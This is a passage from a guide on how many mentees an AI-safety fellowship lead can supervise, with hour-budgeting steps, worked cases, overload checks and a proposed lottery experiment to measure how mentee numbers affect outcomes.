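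The new mentees would then meet the lead one-on-one only three times in a twelve-week programme. If the former fellow has approved a bad project, the lead might not find out until a third of the programme is over. The lead should therefore hold the first of these meetings in week one or two, while the project is still easy to change.

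## Choosing a number and checking that it works

In about half an hour, a lead can work out how many mentees to take on, starting from the aim and the hours available. The number will be rough because it depends on guesses about people the lead has hardly met, so the lead should check it a few weeks into the programme.

1. Fix the aim. A lead who wants papers can limit each project to the time its decisions take. A lead who wants to train future leads should add time to explain those decisions, perhaps half an hour a week per mentee.
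2. Count the hours free for mentoring in an ordinary week. Subtract group meetings, meetings with staff and anything promised to another programme.
3. Estimate how often each project will need a decision from the lead, and how long each will take, given the AI tools mentees now use. Compare this with the time for the weekly meeting and messages, and use the larger figure, because the lead will make most decisions in the meeting. Then add time for drafts.
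4. Subtract the time that continuing mentees will take, perhaps half as much each as a new mentee.
5. Leave slack of about a fifth. For a lead with eight hours a week, that is 19 hours over twelve weeks, enough to cover two missed weeks.
6. Divide the remaining hours by the hours per project and round down. Repeat with a worse guess and a better one to get a range.

### Three worked cases

A dagger marks an assumed value.

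| | First-time lead in theory | Lab researcher with paired mentees | Full-time lead with co-mentors and a research manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim† | Train a researcher | Papers | Train future leads |
| Hours a week for mentoring | 4 | 8 | 16† |
| Slack† | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Group and staff meetings† | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Continuing mentees† | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hours left for new projects | 3.2 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
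| Hours per new project† | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| New projects | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| New mentees | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Range | 1–2 | 4–8 | 3–7 |

The hours per project depend on further assumptions. The theory lead expects to spend 15 minutes a week reading and an hour on each of two decisions, including the explanation. If the mentee needs only one decision a week, the lead has time for two projects. If each conversation takes 90 minutes, a single mentee needs 3.25 hours, slightly more than the 3.2 available. The lead should therefore take one project. A second mentee would fit best as a partner on that project. The pair would take about 2.75 hours a week if they brought two or three one-hour decisions, and neither would be working alone.

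In the lab researcher's stream, the research agenda is established, so each mentee needs a 45-minute decision only once a week. A pair then takes an hour and a half, plus 15 minutes for its draft, so three pairs only just fit. If the group meeting ran ten minutes over, the formula would give two pairs, which is a good reason not to take the rounding too seriously. If mentees need decisions twice as often, and partners settle a quarter of them between themselves, only two pairs fit. Four pairs would fit if each had a 45-minute meeting, 15 minutes of messages and one decision a week. A lead who has seen the applicants work could start with six people, but one who knows them only from application forms should probably start with four.

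The full-time lead has four mentees continuing from earlier cohorts, at 45 minutes a week each. Co-mentors run every other meeting and settle one of each new mentee's two weekly decisions. That leaves the lead with 45 minutes of decisions, 15 minutes of drafts and half an hour of explanation per new mentee each week. On this schedule the lead has time for five new mentees, compared with only three if the lead made both decisions. The co-mentors would together spend nearly four hours a week on the five. Leaving out the explanations would give the lead time for seven, but would defeat the aim of training leads. The estimate assumes that the research manager saves the lead no time, because mentors in the MATS survey reported gaining so little. Even with five new mentees, the lead has to know nine people well enough to write references for them.

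### Dividing places among leads

A programme with too few places for all its leads has to compare leads as well as count their hours. It can weigh an experienced lead's fourth mentee against a new lead's first, as MATS did in winter 2023–24. One way to do this is to estimate the value of each lead's first mentee, second mentee and so on, then give out places in order of value until none remain.

Suppose an experienced lead's first four mentees would add 10, 8, 6 and 5 units of research, and a new lead's first would add 4. If the programme has four places and counts only research, the experienced lead gets all of them. But a new lead also learns to mentor. According to Rocket and colleagues, one mentor in that winter cohort said they would take two or three interns the following summer, but might have had the confidence for only one or two without the winter's experience. If that experience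 is worth another 2 units, the new lead's first mentee adds 6, more than the 5 from the experienced lead's fourth, so the new lead should get the last place.

This method assumes that each extra mentee adds less than the one before. But a project that needs two people may be worth almost nothing with one, so the programme should offer its lead both places or neither.

The value of a place also depends on the rest of the cohort. After the same winter, MATS decided that it had supported too much mechanistic interpretability, which featured in 37% of scholars' talks, and planned to shift places to other areas. MATS also considers whether a mentor already has plenty of students from a university, in which case another scholar may make less difference.

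No lead should get more mentees than their hours allow. When some mentors turned down places for winter 2024–25, MATS decided who should get them using advisers' ratings, the number of mentees advisers recommended and the number each mentor wanted. Only the number a mentor wanted reflects their free time, and only if they have worked out how much they have.

SPAR lets mentors choose how many mentees to take, but generally expects them to meet weekly with each team and weekly or fortnightly with each mentee. A mentor with two teams of four would need four hours a week for hour-long team meetings and fortnightly half-hour individual meetings, not counting time spent reading drafts. Asking mentors to write out this calculation when they apply would probably catch some who have promised too much.

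### Checking for overload in week three or four

By week three or four of a twelve-week programme, mentees have had time to run into delays, and the lead can still address them.

Delays are easiest to measure. Each mentee can note when they first needed a decision and when the lead gave one. A mentee who needs a decision after every 20 hours of work and waits 16 working hours for it can lose 44% of their time, though less if they have other useful work to do. If the typical wait is longer than two working days, the lead should change something.

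Meetings that turn into status reports are another bad sign. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says that a mentee is doing really well if 30 or even 60 minutes a week feels too short to discuss all the results and the mentee has to choose among them. Coding agents have made results easier to produce since he wrote that in 2024, so a crowded meeting is now weaker evidence of progress. After each meeting, the lead can instead write down what the mentee will do differently because of it. If there is nothing to write down after two meetings in a row, the lead is probably only listening to updates.

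The lead should also be able to write down, without notes, the claim each project is testing, the next experiment and the result that would change the plan. Each mentee does the same for their own project, and the two compare answers. If the lead can't do this for two projects out of five, the lead has lost track of those two. If the lead and a mentee give different answers, the mentee may be about to spend a week on the wrong experiment.

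Drafts usually start going unread too late in the project to fix the lead's workload, so the lead should ask each mentee for a one-page plan in week three and track how long it takes to return comments. A lead who can't comment on six one-page plans in a week probably won't be able to review six papers in week eleven.

A single project that does badly on these checks may just be a poor project or a poor match. If most of the lead's projects do badly, the lead probably has too many mentees.

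### Why mentees may not say so

A lead can't count on mentees to report any of this. Scholars sometimes hide problems from mentors who will evaluate them, and Rocket and colleagues add that asking a mentor for more support can feel like a risk to one's reputation.

Asking mentees whether they are happy with their lead doesn't help much either. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort gave their mentors an average of 8.1 out of 10. One scholar wanted more involvement from their mentor but otherwise called them brilliant and always encouraging. Another got a significant part of the programme's value from mentorship but wished the mentor had had more time. By contrast, a scholar who called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS described a mentor who read updates daily, answered questions and sent new ideas several times a week.

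Factual questions are more useful, such as how long the last decision took and what the lead last changed about the project. Someone other than the lead should ask them, ideally a research manager. A programme without research managers could have a staff member call each mentee for ten minutes in week three and tell the lead only what the mentee agrees to share.

### Signs of too few mentees

A lead can also have too few mentees, and nobody is likely to complain about it. The lead may start writing a mentee's code, or answer questions the mentee could have settled in an hour. The mentee then gets less practice making decisions. Meetings may also happen before there is anything new to discuss.

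The hours the lead spends are a better guide. Mentees usually need the most help in the first few weeks, so a lead who uses less than two thirds of the planned hours in each of the first four weeks could probably take another project in the next cohort. Filling the spare hours straight away is risky, because the lead will still have drafts to read.

A lone mentee may also lack colleagues who understand the topic. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a group of five whose members started arranging their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together. They also used the group's chat server so much that the organiser stopped following every conversation. A theory lead with one mentee could provide some of this benefit by sharing a reading group with another lead.

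### Changing course mid-programme

Before giving up a project, an overloaded lead should look for ways to make fewer decisions. Mentees can propose a default with each question, such as "I'll run the smaller experiment on Thursday unless you object." They then don't have to wait for an answer when the decision is easy to reverse, and the lead can keep the meeting for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to drop the main hypothesis.

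If that isn't enough, the lead could narrow the most open project to one experiment and one claim. Two mentees with closely related projects could also merge them, but they would need to do it by about week four and agree who will get credit for what. Otherwise, another researcher could take over one project completely. The new lead would need a few hours to catch up, but the old lead would save far more time than by sharing the project. The programme's staff are the best people to ask, since they may know of a lead with unused hours.

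A lead in that position should usually help on someone else's project rather than take a new mentee in week four, who would have only eight weeks left. Overloaded leads should also accept fewer people for the extension phase or sit out the next cohort. Sending a mentee home because the lead took too many would be unfair and would waste the weeks already spent.

### Testing the number by lottery

None of this shows how much a mentee loses when a lead takes on one more, but a lottery for the last few places could. The programme would ask each lead to rank applicants, give each lead a basic number of mentees, and draw lots for the remaining places.

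Leads have to rank their applicants before the draw that decides who gets an extra mentee. Suppose every lead gets their top three applicants, and half the leads, chosen by the draw, also get their fourth. The programme can then compare the top three mentees of leads who have three with the top three of leads who have four, and any difference beyond chance comes from adding the fourth mentee. Including the fourth mentees in the comparison would make the difference harder to interpret, because they may be weaker than the top three.

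Schools have run similar experiments. Kraft and Lovison (2024), in *The Effect of Student-Tutor Ratios*, randomly assigned 180 pupils aged about 11 to 14 to ten weeks of online maths tutoring, alone or in threes. Pupils tutored alone scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a test (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), but with so few pupils the difference could have been due to chance.

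A lead with an extra mentee may simply work longer, and the lottery would measure the effect of the longer hours as well as that of the larger group. Leads should therefore log their hours. Shah (2026), in *The Trade-off between Quality and Quantity*, avoided a similar problem by keeping the cost per pupil equal. Pupils at a middle school in Indiana had maths tutoring in pairs twice a week, in threes three times a week, or not at all. The pairs gained 0.23 standard deviations over the untutored pupils, while the threes had no significant gain despite attending more sessions. School maths is very different from research, but the result is a reason not to assume that more frequent meetings make up for sharing the lead with more people.

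### How many leads it would take

The number of leads matters more than the number of mentees, because mentees under the same lead tend to do well or badly together. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each side of the comparison needs about

15.7 / *d*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

mentees. Here *m* is the number of mentees compared per lead, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two mentees with the same lead. If *m* is 3 and *r* is 0.2 (an assumption), the experiment needs this many leads in total:

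| Difference to detect | Leads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 60 |
| 0.3 | 164 |
| 0.14 | 748 |

If 20 leads took part in each of three cohorts a year, the programme could detect a large effect after one year and a moderate one in just under three. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the tutoring experiment would take more than twelve years.

It would help to have each lead take part in two cohorts, with the extra mentee in only one of them. The order would be drawn by lot because leads improve with practice. If a lead's strengths and weaknesses carry over from one cohort to the next, a trial with 47 leads taking part twice could detect a difference of 0.3. Several fellowships could also run the same lottery and pool their results.

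Mentees help each other across streams, which could hide part of the effect. If a mentee whose lead is overstretched gets advice from a neighbour's lead, the overstretched group looks better than it should and the other group may look worse. Research managers may also give more time to streams with an extra mentee. The programme could record who helped whom, and leads who share mentees should enter the draw as a single unit. Grouping leads this way would leave fewer units to compare in a programme like the MATS megastream. An applicant who loses a place as a lead's fourth mentee shouldn't get a place with another lead in the experiment, since that would change the other lead's group.

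### Whether the results would mean much

Leads' ratings of their mentees are the easiest results to collect and probably the least trustworthy. Leads know whether they got an extra mentee, and may rate the others by how rushed they felt. Similarly, in Kraft and Lovison's study, tutors who had taught both one-on-one and in groups rated pupils' progress and engagement 0.92 standard deviations higher when teaching one-on-one, over six times the difference in test scores. The ratings may have picked up something the test missed, but a mentoring trial shouldn't depend on ratings like these.

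Ratings at the end of a fellowship also come early. People who hire alignment researchers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A lead with too many mentees would have even less evidence for making that distinction.

People who don't know which leads got an extra mentee could grade the work instead. MATS already has much of what this would require. In winter 2023–24, ten alumni graded every scholar's research plan against a rubric, and the audience graded the final talks. Each talk received 15 evaluations on average. The audience included the scholars' friends, so it would be safer to use the plans and final write-ups.

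Papers are harder to bias but slow to appear, so the programme should count them at a fixed time, perhaps a year after the fellowship. It should also decide beforehand how to count a paper by three mentees, because counting it three times would favour leads who put all their mentees on one project.

Many mentees care most about the jobs they get later, but those jobs depend heavily on luck. According to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD program are expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application. Applicants are also rejected because an employer has no budget or wants a different skill. The essay quotes Beth Barnes, who was nearly fired twice and later ran an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center.

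Noise of this kind doesn't favour either group, but it makes a real difference harder to see. If half the variation in an outcome is noise, the experiment needs twice as many leads. Jobs have another problem as a measure, because an overstretched lead may write a less detailed reference. A mentee could then miss out on a job despite having learned just as much, which is a real harm of a large group but not evidence of worse research.

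The blind grade for the final write-up would probably be the best main result, with papers and jobs a year later as supporting evidence. The programme should publish that choice before the first draw, as Shah did with his analysis plan. The log of waiting times would be useful much sooner, since it could show within a single cohort whether the top three mentees waited longer after a fourth arrived.

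Most leads in such a lottery would go from two or three mentees to three or four, so even a clear result would be of limited help to a lead with seven who is considering an eighth.
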